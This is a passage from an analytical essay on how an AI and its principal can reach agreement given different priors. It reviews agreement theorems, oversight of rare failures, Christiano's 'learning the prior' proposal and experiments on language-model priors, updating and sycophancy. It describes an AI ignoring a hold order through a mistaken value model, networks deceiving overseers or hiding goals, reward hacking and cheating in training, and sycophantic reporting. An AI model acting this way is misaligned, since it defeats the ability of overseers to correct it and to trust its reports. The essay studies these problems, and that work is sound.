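If 90% of the tests pass, the principal sees what she would expect from a good batch. The AI did not expect this pass rate from either a good batch or a bad one. It therefore attributes the result to a possibility it had given only 1% probability, that the tests carry no information about the goods, and returns to its prior. If 92% pass, their positions are reversed. Before the tests, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. Afterward, both predict the same pass rate in future tests, so an audit that compared only those predictions would miss their disagreement about the batch.

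Further passes could fail to raise the AI's confidence, odd as that may seem. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this with the example of a university president who is considering a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there by the candidate would impress her and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt the chair's claim.

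The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues is that for every model in which agents know how to read the signals, some vanishingly small doubt about how to read them leads to lasting disagreement, though other small doubts don't. In one standard family of cases, disagreement persists if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. A principal would rarely know which of these describes her AI. She also couldn't rely on seeing her opinions and the AI's converge, because Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two agents' beliefs can stay close for a long time and then separate.

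The agents in this model never observe the truth directly. The firm is in a better position than they are if customers return bad goods, because returns would show which batches were bad without anyone interpreting a test. The problem is more serious for decisions whose results nobody can check.

### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much parties with different priors must communicate to reach agreement. The model has N agents, human or AI, and M tasks, each with up to D possible states. For each task, each agent uses its own prior to estimate an objective, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state. The agents succeed if, with high probability, every two agents' estimates are within ε of each other.

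The method has two stages. The agents announce their estimates in turn and refine their information partitions. After each round, a linear programme looks for a single prior that could have produced everyone's current posteriors. Once one exists, the agents adopt it and continue with Aaronson's procedure for agents who share a prior. For one task and two agents, Nayebi gives an upper bound on the number of messages proportional to

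D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With a common prior, Aaronson's bound did not depend on the number of states at all. Here it grows in proportion to D, and 30 yes-or-no facts already make about a billion states. For the general case, the bound is MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), up to a constant.

The proof that the first stage succeeds assumes that as long as the agents disagree, someone will soon hear a surprising message and learn from it. This doesn't happen in the batch example. Once both know that the test passed, the AI that started at 0.1 is at 0.5 and the principal is at 0.931. If each knows the other's prior, each can predict exactly what the other will say. Neither can tell a good batch from a bad one, so no message can refine their partitions. No single prior gives both 0.5 and 0.931 on the same evidence, so the linear programme has no solution and the first stage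 never ends. A theorem by Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet guarantees a common prior once the partitions are fine enough. Here, that would require at least one of them to know whether the batch is good, and by then the difference in priors would hardly matter.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which apply however cleverly the agents communicate. Some problems require a number of bits proportional to at least

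MN² log(1/ε).

The proof in the 2025 version uses agents who share a prior, so this bound doesn't come from differing priors. A second bound covers agents who first construct a common prior in a particular way and whose beliefs change only gradually with each bit. It replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the priors are, so it also depends on the number of states, D.

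Nayebi concludes from these bounds that encoding "all human values" in an AI is intractable, and that people should choose a small set of objectives. In slides for a June 2026 talk, Nayebi suggests choosing values specific to one setting, such as coding, or a widely accepted value such as corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and doesn't resist being shut down.

The first lower bound supports this less than it seems to. If we ignore the unknown constant, one person and one AI need about seven bits per task to agree to within 0.01. A thousand tasks would take about 7,000 bits, which is less than a page of text. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of separate objectives is astronomical, for example if every possible state needs its own. The factor N² also comes from adding up the bits for every pair of agents, as though each had to inform the others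 separately. If one announcement can reach everybody, the total should grow more slowly.

### Rare cases and oversight

Agents with limited computing power have to sample possible states, like the agents in Aaronson's work, and the upper bound on the time Nayebi's method needs then grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior and very loose standards, the bound is about 10 to the power of 10^13 basic operations. This bound applies to only one method, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long.

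A lower bound for sampling methods is more informative. If two agents' priors differ by ν, then in some cases every sampling method needs at least about 1/ν samples before the first message. Suppose one batch in a million has a dangerous defect, and the principal and the AI disagree only about such batches. They will typically have to sample about a million batches to find one, and until then they can seem to agree about everything.

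Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable across a large range of situations. Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on the objective it was given without doing what people wanted. He recommends that overseers concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake instead of covering all situations equally.

Targeted oversight makes sense for rare and serious failures. An overseer who knows that a certain solvent causes the defect can test batches made with it and ignore most of the rest. But this depends on knowing where to look, and the most worrying defect may be one that nobody has thought of. The sampling result shows that rare disagreements can go unnoticed, but it doesn't by itself show that reward hacking is inevitable, because the agents in the model all cooperate rather than try to exploit gaps.

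### Does agreement make an AI aligned?

Nayebi models alignment as agreement because this describes a best case, in which the agents are rational and want to cooperate. If agreement is inefficient even then, he argues, people should avoid relying on it in practice, where conditions are worse. He adds that a person has good reason to cooperate, because the AI is trying to agree with her about an objective she already prefers.

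A lower bound carries over in this way only if good decisions require agreement. They don't always require it, since the AI with a prior of 0.3 makes every shipping decision correctly while its estimates stay far from the principal's. Nayebi notes that agents can use the model to agree on the best action instead of on a probability. That is closer to what the principal needs, and she and the AI might already agree on the best action before they exchange any messages.

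An AI can also agree with its principal without being aligned, as with the reckless AI. Nayebi's agents all estimate the same objective, but the condition for success doesn't require any of them to act on it.

The condition also doesn't specify whether the AI or the principal should change their mind. If the AI that starts at 0.98 persuades the principal to adopt its prior, the two agree perfectly and ship every batch. Her expected loss under her original prior is 0.2 per batch. Nayebi intends the AI to adapt to the person, but this outcome would also count as a success by his measure.

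### The uses of an adviser who disagrees

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied an adviser who wants what the principal wants but openly holds a different prior. The adviser must work to find evidence, and he can withhold it but not falsify it. They found that a difference of opinion makes him work harder, because he expects the evidence to move the principal toward his view, but also makes him more likely to hide evidence that would not. On balance, a principal who can choose among many advisers does best with one who disagrees with her somewhat. She should keep the decision herself, because delegation can remove the adviser's reason to investigate.

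The batch example shows both effects. Suppose testing takes effort from the AI, which must show the principal a record of any pass. She holds the batch if there is no record.

| AI's prior | Most it would pay to test as an adviser | Most it would pay to test if it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The AI with a prior of 0.9 thinks that most batches are good and that the principal is wasting them, so it places a high value on a record that could change her mind. With authority to ship, it would ship without a test anyway, so testing would only save it from a few mistakes. At a cost of 0.2, the AI tests every batch as an adviser and earns her 0.46, but with authority it ships everything untested and loses her 0.2.

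The gain depends on the direction of the disagreement. An AI with a prior of 0.3, acting as an adviser, would give up only 0.13 to test, because it mostly agrees with the principal's habit of holding.

In *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (2010), Eric Van den Steen studies who should have authority when people openly disagree. People with different priors value control because each expects to decide better than the others. Control is worth most to whoever has the largest stake in the result, so he argues that the same person should have both control and the largest stake. In the batch example, the AI that starts at 0.98 expects a gain of 0.94 from shipping each batch, and the principal expects a loss of 0.2. If the firm bears all the losses, Van den Steen's reasoning favours leaving the decision with her, however confident the AI is.

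*Culture Clash* (2010) found that shared beliefs in a company lead to more delegation and less monitoring, but also less experimentation and information gathering. A principal who chooses an AI for its similar prior may therefore find it easier to delegate, but learn less.

### A wrong prior about what the principal wants

The AI's prior may also be wrong about the principal's preferences. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the AI treats her instructions as evidence about what she values, so an order to stop gives it a reason to stop. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the AI can lose this reason if its designers made a mistake in its model of her preferences.

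Suppose a batch has failed the test, so both parties think the probability that it is good is 0.143, and the principal orders the AI to hold it. She loses 2 if a bad batch ships. Because of a programming error, the AI is certain that she loses only 0.1, and it also believes that 5% of her orders are mistakes. It concludes that this order is one of them and ships the batch. Repeating the order doesn't change the AI's decision, because its prior gives zero probability to a larger loss, which is the only thing that would make the order sensible.

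If the AI had given the true cost a probability of 1%, her first order would have raised that probability to about 16%. The expected payoff of shipping would then have been about −0.2, so the AI would have obeyed. As with merging opinions, it matters a great deal whether the truth has a small prior probability or none.

Carey concluded that an AI's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions than the correctness of its entire prior and model of human values. For example, it could depend on the correctness of one small component that engineers have verified. He also pointed out that simple ways of achieving this within the framework have their own problems.

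## When the shared prior is wrong

Carey's AI ignored a sensible order because its prior was wrong and the principal's was right. If the two share a wrong prior, the principal never gives the order. The agreement theorems don't rule this out. Aumann's proof shows that both posteriors equal P(A | S) whatever probabilities P assigns, and no step depends on whether P matches how often batches are actually good.

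### The cost of a shared mistake

In the earlier case of a shared mistake, the principal and the AI both started with a 0.6 probability that a batch was good, when only 10% were. As a result, half the batches to which they then gave a 0.931 probability of being good were bad. Out of 1,000 batches, the AI ships 90 good ones, which gain the firm 90, and 90 bad ones, which lose it 180. The firm loses 0.09 per batch on average.

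An AI with the accurate prior of 0.1 would hold every batch and lose nothing. But the principal has to compare the two AIs using her own prior, which makes the accurate one look worse on every measure.

| | As the principal expects (60% good) | In fact (10% good) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per batch, AI that starts at 0.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Payoff per batch, AI that starts at 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error, AI that starts at 0.6 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
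| Mean squared error, AI that starts at 0.1 | 0.204 | 0.055 |

If the prior the principal shares with the AI is wrong, reasoning more carefully won't help her. Good's theorem, the reflection principle and total trust all rely on her own probabilities, so using any of them would lead her to favour an AI that copies her prior.

If she chooses an AI with her own prior, she loses the disagreement that might have warned her, but she expects to do worse with an AI that has a different prior, and she may be right. For example, an AI that starts at 0.98 also disagrees with her, and it would ship all 1,000 batches at an average loss of 1.7. She could let one AI decide and ask another, with a different prior, for its opinion. That would give her the warning, but she would still need some way to tell which AI to believe.

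A wrong prior doesn't always do harm. If a fraction g of batches is good, an AI that follows the test earns 1.1g − 0.2 per batch, which is positive whenever g is above about 0.18. If 30% of batches were good, half as many as both parties believe, following the test would still be the best policy. More evidence also helps. With two independent 90% tests, an AI with a prior of 0.6 ships only when both tests pass, and so does an AI with a prior of 0.1. If 10% of batches are good, either AI earns 0.063 per batch. The principal would have expected 0.478, but no other way of using the two tests would have earned more.

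### Finding out which prior is better

The first sign of a problem could come before the firm sells anything. With a prior of 0.6, the principal and the AI expect 58% of batches to pass, but only 18% do. They might conclude that the goods are worse than they thought, or that the test is rejecting good batches. To settle this, they need to find out how some of the batches turned out.

Suppose the principal is 99% sure that 60% of batches are good in the long run, and leaves a 1% chance that only 10% are. She ships ten batches that passed, and five of them are bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to the 10% rate rises from 1% to about 90%. The bad batches have cost the firm 5, but she learns quickly, as long as she gave the true rate some probability to begin with.

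Checking calibration would reveal the same error, but calibration alone isn't enough to choose between the AIs. An AI that ignored the test and gave every batch a probability of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling good batches from bad ones. A score such as the mean squared error also rewards forecasts that separate the two. The AI with the accurate prior has a mean squared error of 0.055, against 0.102 for the copy. The AI that ignored the test would score 0.09, so the copy's wrong prior more than cancels the value of its test.

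The principal could easily miss this error if she looked only at the copy's average score. She expected 0.089 and got 0.102, a difference unlikely to alarm her. She would notice the error if she checked the batches at 0.931 separately, or if she scored a second AI with a different prior on the same batches. That is a good reason to keep such an AI even if it never makes a decision.

Excessive pessimism is harder to detect from sales. If 60% of batches are good but the AI starts with a prior of 0.1 that a batch is good, it holds all of them. No customer receives one, so the firm doesn't find out that most were good. To learn this, the firm would have to open some of the held batches or ship a few against the AI's advice.

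### Rare and unrepeatable questions

Track records help least with rare, dangerous events, where mistakes may matter most. Suppose the principal thinks that one batch in 100,000 has a dangerous defect, and the AI thinks it is one in 1,000. After 500 batches without a defect, the evidence favours her figure by only about 1.6 to 1. It takes about 3,000 clean batches to reach 20 to 1. Scoring the two estimates by squared error barely separates them. If the AI is right, her estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, but her average score is worse than the AI's by only about 0.000001.

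Some questions have no record of past outcomes to check advisers against. For example, a firm may enter a particular market only once. If one adviser gives success a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1, a failure favours the second by only 2.25 to 1, and the firm learns of it after spending the money. The usual remedy is to score both advisers on other questions and assume that their skill carries over. But someone has to judge which questions are similar enough, and that judgment also depends on a prior.

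Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gives an example of a record that fits a good rule and a bad one equally well. In a set of labelled photographs of dogs, every husky is on snow. The labels fit the rule that huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like, but they also fit the rule that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has a lot of white pixels. Both rules get the same score on these photographs, however many there are. Most people would reject the second rule at once, but a neural network might learn it and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

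### A neural network's implicit prior

A neural network's prior is implicit, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* roughly equates it with the network's inductive biases, meaning whatever in its design and training makes it more likely to learn some rules than others. Fine-tuned language models show biases like the one in the husky example. According to *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, if a pattern such as a repeated phrase runs through the training data, a model can learn a behavior that it shows only when that pattern is present.

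In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this implicit prior differs from a thoughtful person's and that the difference is a safety problem. A network with a poor prior needs more data, which might be only a nuisance. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his two more serious concerns.

The first concern is about questions whose answers nobody can check. A network could learn to give the answers that look best to its overseers instead of true ones. That may be the simpler policy, because it involves only what people can verify. People who relied on such answers could lose out to AI systems that use everything they know for their own ends. The other concern is that a simple program with some unrelated goal might predict well only because accurate predictions serve that goal for now. It might stop predicting accurately once nobody could check its predictions or alter it.

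More data might not prevent this. A prior P is *universal* if, for every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for all possible data x. With enough data, any two universal priors lead to the same conclusions. With limited data, the best explanation under a universal prior may be a program with a better prior of its own. Christiano compared this to a programming language so clumsy that every character has to appear ten times. In such a language, the shortest way to write a long program may be to build a better language first and use that. He worried that the program with the better prior might also have goals.

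Christiano thought it unclear how serious these problems would be in practice, and others have doubted the premise. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* objects that a similar argument about AI goals relies on an undefended claim that training favours bad ones. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that alien motivations make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but argues that how well existing systems already generalise is somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring for questions whose answers nobody can check.

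### Christiano's proposal

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, suggested a way to make a network generalise from a person's prior instead of its own. Let D be a set of past cases with known answers, and let D* be a set of new questions, which may be of a different kind. If both sets were small, a person could study D and answer D* herself. If only D* were large, she could answer a random sample of it, and a network could learn to predict her answers to the rest. The network would then face only the kind of question it was trained on. The difficult case is when D is also too large for anyone to study. Christiano's method for this case works as follows:

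1. A search procedure proposes some background material, Z. In the simplest version, this is a few pages of assumptions, models and estimates.
2. People judge how plausible Z is without looking at D. This gives Prior(Z).
3. People look at single cases from D and judge how likely the answer y to question x would be if Z were true. This gives P(y | x, Z).
4. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgment, so the search can try many versions of Z. It looks for the version with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum covers every case in D.
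5. People use the winning version, Z*, to answer a sample of questions from D*, and a network learns to imitate their answers.

Barnes adds that people could compare two versions of Z instead of putting a number on each, which would be easier.

The firm could use this method on its own records. Suppose D contains 20 past batches, two of them good. The principal gives a prior probability of 0.99 to the version of Z in which 60% of batches are good in the long run, and 0.01 to the version in which 10% are. With natural logarithms, the totals are about −17.5 and −11.1, so the second version is chosen. She reaches the  conclusion her own prior would have led to if she had studied all the records, but she only has to judge one claim or one batch at a time. In the husky example, both rules fit the photographs equally well, so the choice depends on Prior(Z), and people give the white-pixel rule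 a low value.

So the method can correct the principal's estimate of how many batches are good, but it keeps her prior about which explanations are plausible. If she gives the true explanation a probability of zero, or if the records can't distinguish it from a false one she prefers, the AI will inherit her mistake. The dilemma about copying a prior remains, though people may have nothing better to go on than their own considered judgment.

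If Z were only a few pages of background material, the system could do little better than a person with good notes. Christiano therefore wanted Z to be as large as a library, with AI systems helping people use it. For example, two systems might debate what Z implies about a question and cite short passages for a human judge.

### Objections to the proposal

Barnes writes that a suitable Z is difficult to find because long texts are hard to search through and some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. A blind person who had to label photographs from written instructions would need to do calculations pixel by pixel. It is even less clear what instructions would help someone predict how a protein folds. Barnes suggests that Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But the search might label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the wrong label would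 fit the original photographs just as well. To prevent this, people would have to notice that the label didn't match the network's structure.

Christiano later came to think Z would have to look something like the structure of the unaligned network itself. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, made a similar suggestion in 2022. *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the proposal might then amount to a version of Microscope AI, an earlier idea in which people study what a network has learned and use that knowledge without running it. Either plan would work only if people could understand what the network knows.

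The plausibility of a very large Z is also hard to judge. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and a person is 99% sure of each, the probability that they are all true is about 0.00004. Real statements are related in complicated ways, and people can think about only a few at once. Irving pointed out that a language model can move by tiny steps from a sentence about huskies to one about tomatoes, so any statement may be closely related to a great many others. He speculated that the probability of Z might still follow from the probabilities of small groups of its statements.

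*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probabilities of pairs of events don't always determine the probability that all the events occur together. With the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", any two occur together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If the last event is instead "2 or 3", any two still occur together with probability 1/4, but all three never do. In a debate, a dishonest AI could therefore cite correct probabilities for every pair and still mislead the judge about how likely all the events are to occur together.

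Even if people could find and judge a good Z, the network in the last step might still fail in rare cases. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a network that trains on N answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same source. If each answer has a 1/(10N) probability of being catastrophic, the network has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average performance and that developers would need something else to handle rare failures.

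Rohin Shah objected that training an AI to generalise as people do doesn't ensure that it will. The AI might secretly want power and answer as people would only while that was useful. *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees that the proposal does little about this problem, even though the problem was one of the concerns that motivated the proposal. Barnes herself said in an interview that no version she knew of seemed likely to work, but that the direction seemed right.

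### Storing what a model learns in plain English

Biddulph and colleagues (2026) later experimented with a related idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. Instead of changing language models' weights, they had a language model repeatedly revise the models' instructions to earn more reward, so people could read most of what the system learned. One reader noticed big similarities to Barnes's version of Christiano's proposal and knew of no other experiments on it.

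Biddulph and colleagues used three tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. In another, the model earned reward for agreeing with the dubious beliefs of users who trusted AI advice, but not with those of sceptical users. When the revised instructions led to frequent cheating, the instructions usually described the cheating explicitly. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through ordinary reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the passages about cheating from the instructions generally reduced it and kept the legitimate improvements.

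The instructions serve as Z here, but the search optimizes only for reward and has no equivalent of Prior(Z). Human judgment enters only if a person later reads the instructions and removes what looks wrong. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. And if a model already cheats without being told to, the instructions may never include it. So this method can reveal much of what a model learns during the search, but it may miss the habits the model started with, which are part of its implicit prior.

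### When a good prior is unnecessary

Jessica Taylor argues in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* that an AI can sometimes serve its user without a good prior. Her argument concerns competition for things useful for almost any purpose, such as money. In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people disagree because they have different priors, so some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue light.

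If the user expects a green sun, her AI should buy green-absorbing panels. If she hasn't made up her mind, or the AI can't find out what she believes, it can copy the market. Suppose everyone together buys 100 panels, 60 for green light and 40 for blue, and ten of them are hers. If her AI buys six for green and four for blue, she will have 10% of the energy whichever colour the sun turns, though she might have done better with a firm opinion.

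Taylor applies this to an aligned AI that has to compete with an unaligned one. If the aligned AI's designers can estimate the unaligned AI's effective prior on questions that are hard to check, they can give their own AI a similar prior, and it will stay competitive whatever the answers turn out to be. They don't need to know whether the unaligned AI thinks a blue sun is unlikely or just cares less about futures with one, because it buys the same panels either way. This avoids the earlier problem that an agent's prior can't be inferred from its choices.

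But the strategy protects only the user's position relative to her competitors. If a firm's rivals all share the wrong prior of 0.6 and ship whatever passes the test, copying them will preserve the firm's market share, but it will lose 0.09 per batch as they do, when it could have lost nothing by holding. Copying also gives no protection if the competitors' choices could lead to a disaster for everyone. Taylor sets such disasters aside, expecting them to be easier to deal with once researchers have thought through how to keep power in human hands.

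## Whether present AI systems meet the conditions

In most of the cases so far, the principal knew that the AI started from a certain prior, updated by Bayes' rule and reported truthfully. Developers train language models to predict text and then to follow instructions, not to meet these conditions, so only experiments can show whether a model has anything like a prior and whether it updates as a Bayesian would. Most of the experiments below tested models that had been replaced by October 2026.

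### Human-like priors

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method from psychology. They told GPT-4 the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains.

If the model draws each answer from its posterior, its answers end up following its prior. Suppose a lifespan comes from the model's prior and an age comes from that lifespan by the rule above. The pair then has the joint probabilities that the model assigns to lifespans and ages. Replacing the lifespan with a fresh draw from the posterior, given the age, leaves them unchanged, so the new lifespan also follows the prior. Chains that start elsewhere move towards the prior, because each round passes on only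 one age and the influence of the starting value fades.

Zhu and Griffiths compared the results with priors that earlier experimenters had elicited from people in the same way. They compared them by eye because the human data were available only as published charts. The human and GPT-4 priors looked alike for the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and everyday quantities such as the running times of films. The clearest exception was the length of the pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate it because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's figures were more realistic. On this question, a principal would do better with an AI that had GPT-4's prior than with one that shared her own.

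The method can also produce something that looks like a prior but isn't one, as Cui and Yu (2025) show in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* In the coin version, the experimenter shows the model ten tosses, asks how many heads it expects in a hundred, and uses the answer to generate the next ten. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and just repeats the proportion it has seen. After seven heads in ten it predicts 70 in a hundred, and the next ten tosses might contain eight heads, or five. Eventually all ten come up the same, so the model predicts 100 heads or none, and every later toss matches. The expected number of heads is the same in every round, so 70% of chains that start with seven heads end at all heads and 30% at all tails. Someone who took this for a prior would conclude that the model expects any given coin to land the same way every time.

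Zhu and Griffiths found a U-shaped pattern in GPT-4, and earlier experimenters found it in people. The resemblance may mean only that GPT-4 and people both tend to repeat the proportion they have just seen.

A real prior should emerge from any reasonable starting value, so Cui and Yu varied the starting value for six models from 2024. On coin flips, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value, as they would for a model with no opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 0.5 from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled towards the low end. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoids predicting zero heads. A model can therefore pass this test and still give a misleading result. On lifespans, all six models settled on similar distributions wherever they started.

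In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They used the Trust Game, in which player A sends player B part of a $10 budget, the experimenter triples it, and B decides how much to return. The models predicted what share B would return. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains per model from nine starting values, and the predictions stabilised for every model, typically within 20 rounds. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that B would return less than people do. A model's general ability was not significantly related to how human-like its prior was.

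Suppose the principal gives "good" a probability of 0.6. An AI whose prior diverged from hers by 0.130 (in natural logarithms) would give it about 0.35 or 0.83. Either AI would make the same shipping decisions as she would after the 90% test.

However, the human pattern in this study comes from a meta-analysis of how much people actually returned (37.2% on average), not what they expect. GPT-4.1's prior is therefore close to accurate for such games, but it matches people's expectations only if those are accurate too. An average over many people also may not resemble a particular principal's prior.

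The elicited prior helped predict GPT-4.1's own decisions when it played B. The typical error was 0.119, compared with 0.161 for a uniform prior and 0.127 for the human prior. This suggests that the method measures something real, at least for that model.

### Updating on evidence

As in the batch example, a Bayesian expects its estimate after new evidence to equal, on average, its present estimate. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, and experimenters can test for it without knowing a model's prior.

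*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model saw 50 tosses of a biased coin and then continued the sequence, with each toss it invented added to its input. The invented tosses contain no new information, so a Bayesian's forecast for the last should on average match its forecast for the first. Over 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins tested. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that used invented patient records in ordinary language.

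Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. This is right if it means the models are not exactly Bayesian. But small errors accumulate along a sequence, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. A model that errs on 1% of tosses will err at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 tosses and in 63% of sequences of 100. Failures on long sequences are therefore weaker evidence than failures on short ones.

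*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to a model's successive answers to a question. If the property holds, the model's probabilities converge, and one can treat the limit as its settled belief. A principal would have a definite belief to compare with her own only in that case.

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model more chances to drift. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. A separate model read the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score M is the slope in

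change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

M is zero for a Bayesian. If M is 0.1, the model tends to become surer of its initial view as it reasons. For example, if it starts at 0.4 on one question and 0.8 on another, its beliefs will on average be 0.44 apart after one step of reasoning instead of 0.40.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Random errors by the model that scored the beliefs can't explain the positive values. If an early belief gets too high a score by chance, the next score will probably be lower, which would push M below zero. Part of the pattern might come from style, if models start tentatively and write more firmly as they go on. Even so, a principal who reads only the conclusion can't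 tell how much of the AI's confidence comes from evidence and how much from its first impression.

He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each question. In these debates, none of the 18 forecasting set-ups drifted significantly, but 11 of the 18 set-ups for papers did.

Developers can train a model to update better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models as assistants that recommend flights to a simulated user with hidden preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Because there were only 624 possible users, the researchers could calculate what a perfect Bayesian would recommend. After the last round, the perfect Bayesian chose the user's preferred flight 81% of the time. Eight unmodified models, including GPT-4.1 Mini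 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose it between 37% and 58% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most improved little after the first round.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways, either on the users' actual choices or on the Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong.

| Accuracy after the last round | Before training | Trained on the users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian's recommendations |
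|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the right answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought a model trained on such guesses would learn to stay uncertain. In the first round, the right answer is the user's choice, which depends on preferences that no assistant could know yet, while the Bayesian's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The training also carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

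A model could imitate a Bayesian's choices without having a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for those beliefs inside the two trained Gemma models using *probes*, simple statistical models that estimate what a network represents from its internal activity. The middle layers of both models represented beliefs about the user, and the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the perfect Bayesian's. The Bayesian-trained model also made the same recommendation as the perfect Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on users' choices. When it chose differently, it gave an average probability of 52% to the perfect Bayesian's second choice and 17% to the perfect Bayesian's last choice.

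Tsvilodub and colleagues could also change the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations to some extent by injecting a particular prior into its internal activity. The model trained on users' choices represented more about the user than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as that model's. So even if a principal could verify that an AI holds her beliefs, she would still need to check that it acts on them.

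The agreement theorems also require the principal to be Bayesian. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states and combinations of states. A candidate can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Missouri, but 58.5% of people's judgments about such combinations contained this kind of error, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5's. The probability that Biden would win a state and the probability that Trump would win it should add up to 1. People's answers missed this by about 0.25 on average, and GPT-5's by less than 0.0001.

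If an AI treated such a person's stated probabilities as a Bayesian's posterior, it would often be wrong about what she had seen. But consistent probabilities aren't necessarily accurate. GPT-5, told to answer as if the result were still unknown, gave Trump a higher probability than Biden of winning Georgia, which Biden won.

### Honest and stable reports

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's stated or implied view. It appears to be pervasive in leading models, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). The paper cites one study in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows, and another that traced the behaviour to late layers of the network, where models override learned factual knowledge. *BeliefShift* (2026) credits the first systematic analysis to Sharma and colleagues, who found that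 models trained on human feedback were especially prone to endorse users' opinions regardless of the facts.

An AI is sometimes right to move towards the user's view. When the AI's test passed and the principal's failed, the AI was right to go from 0.931 to 0.6 after hearing her estimate. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by treating a user's belief as possible evidence. It compares the probabilities a model states when a belief is presented in the abstract, when a third party holds it and when the user holds it. If the model moves further when the user holds the belief than when a third party does, the extra movement looks like sycophancy, unless the model has reason to think the user is better informed.

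To see how sycophancy affects the value of agreement, suppose the principal tells the AI she thinks a batch is good. With probability s, the AI agrees whatever its test shows. Otherwise, it reports the result of its 90% test. Overall, the AI agrees with probability s + 0.9(1 − s) if the batch is good and s + 0.1(1 − s) if it is bad.

| s | Her probability of "good" if the AI agrees | Her probability of "good" if it disagrees |
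|---|---|---|
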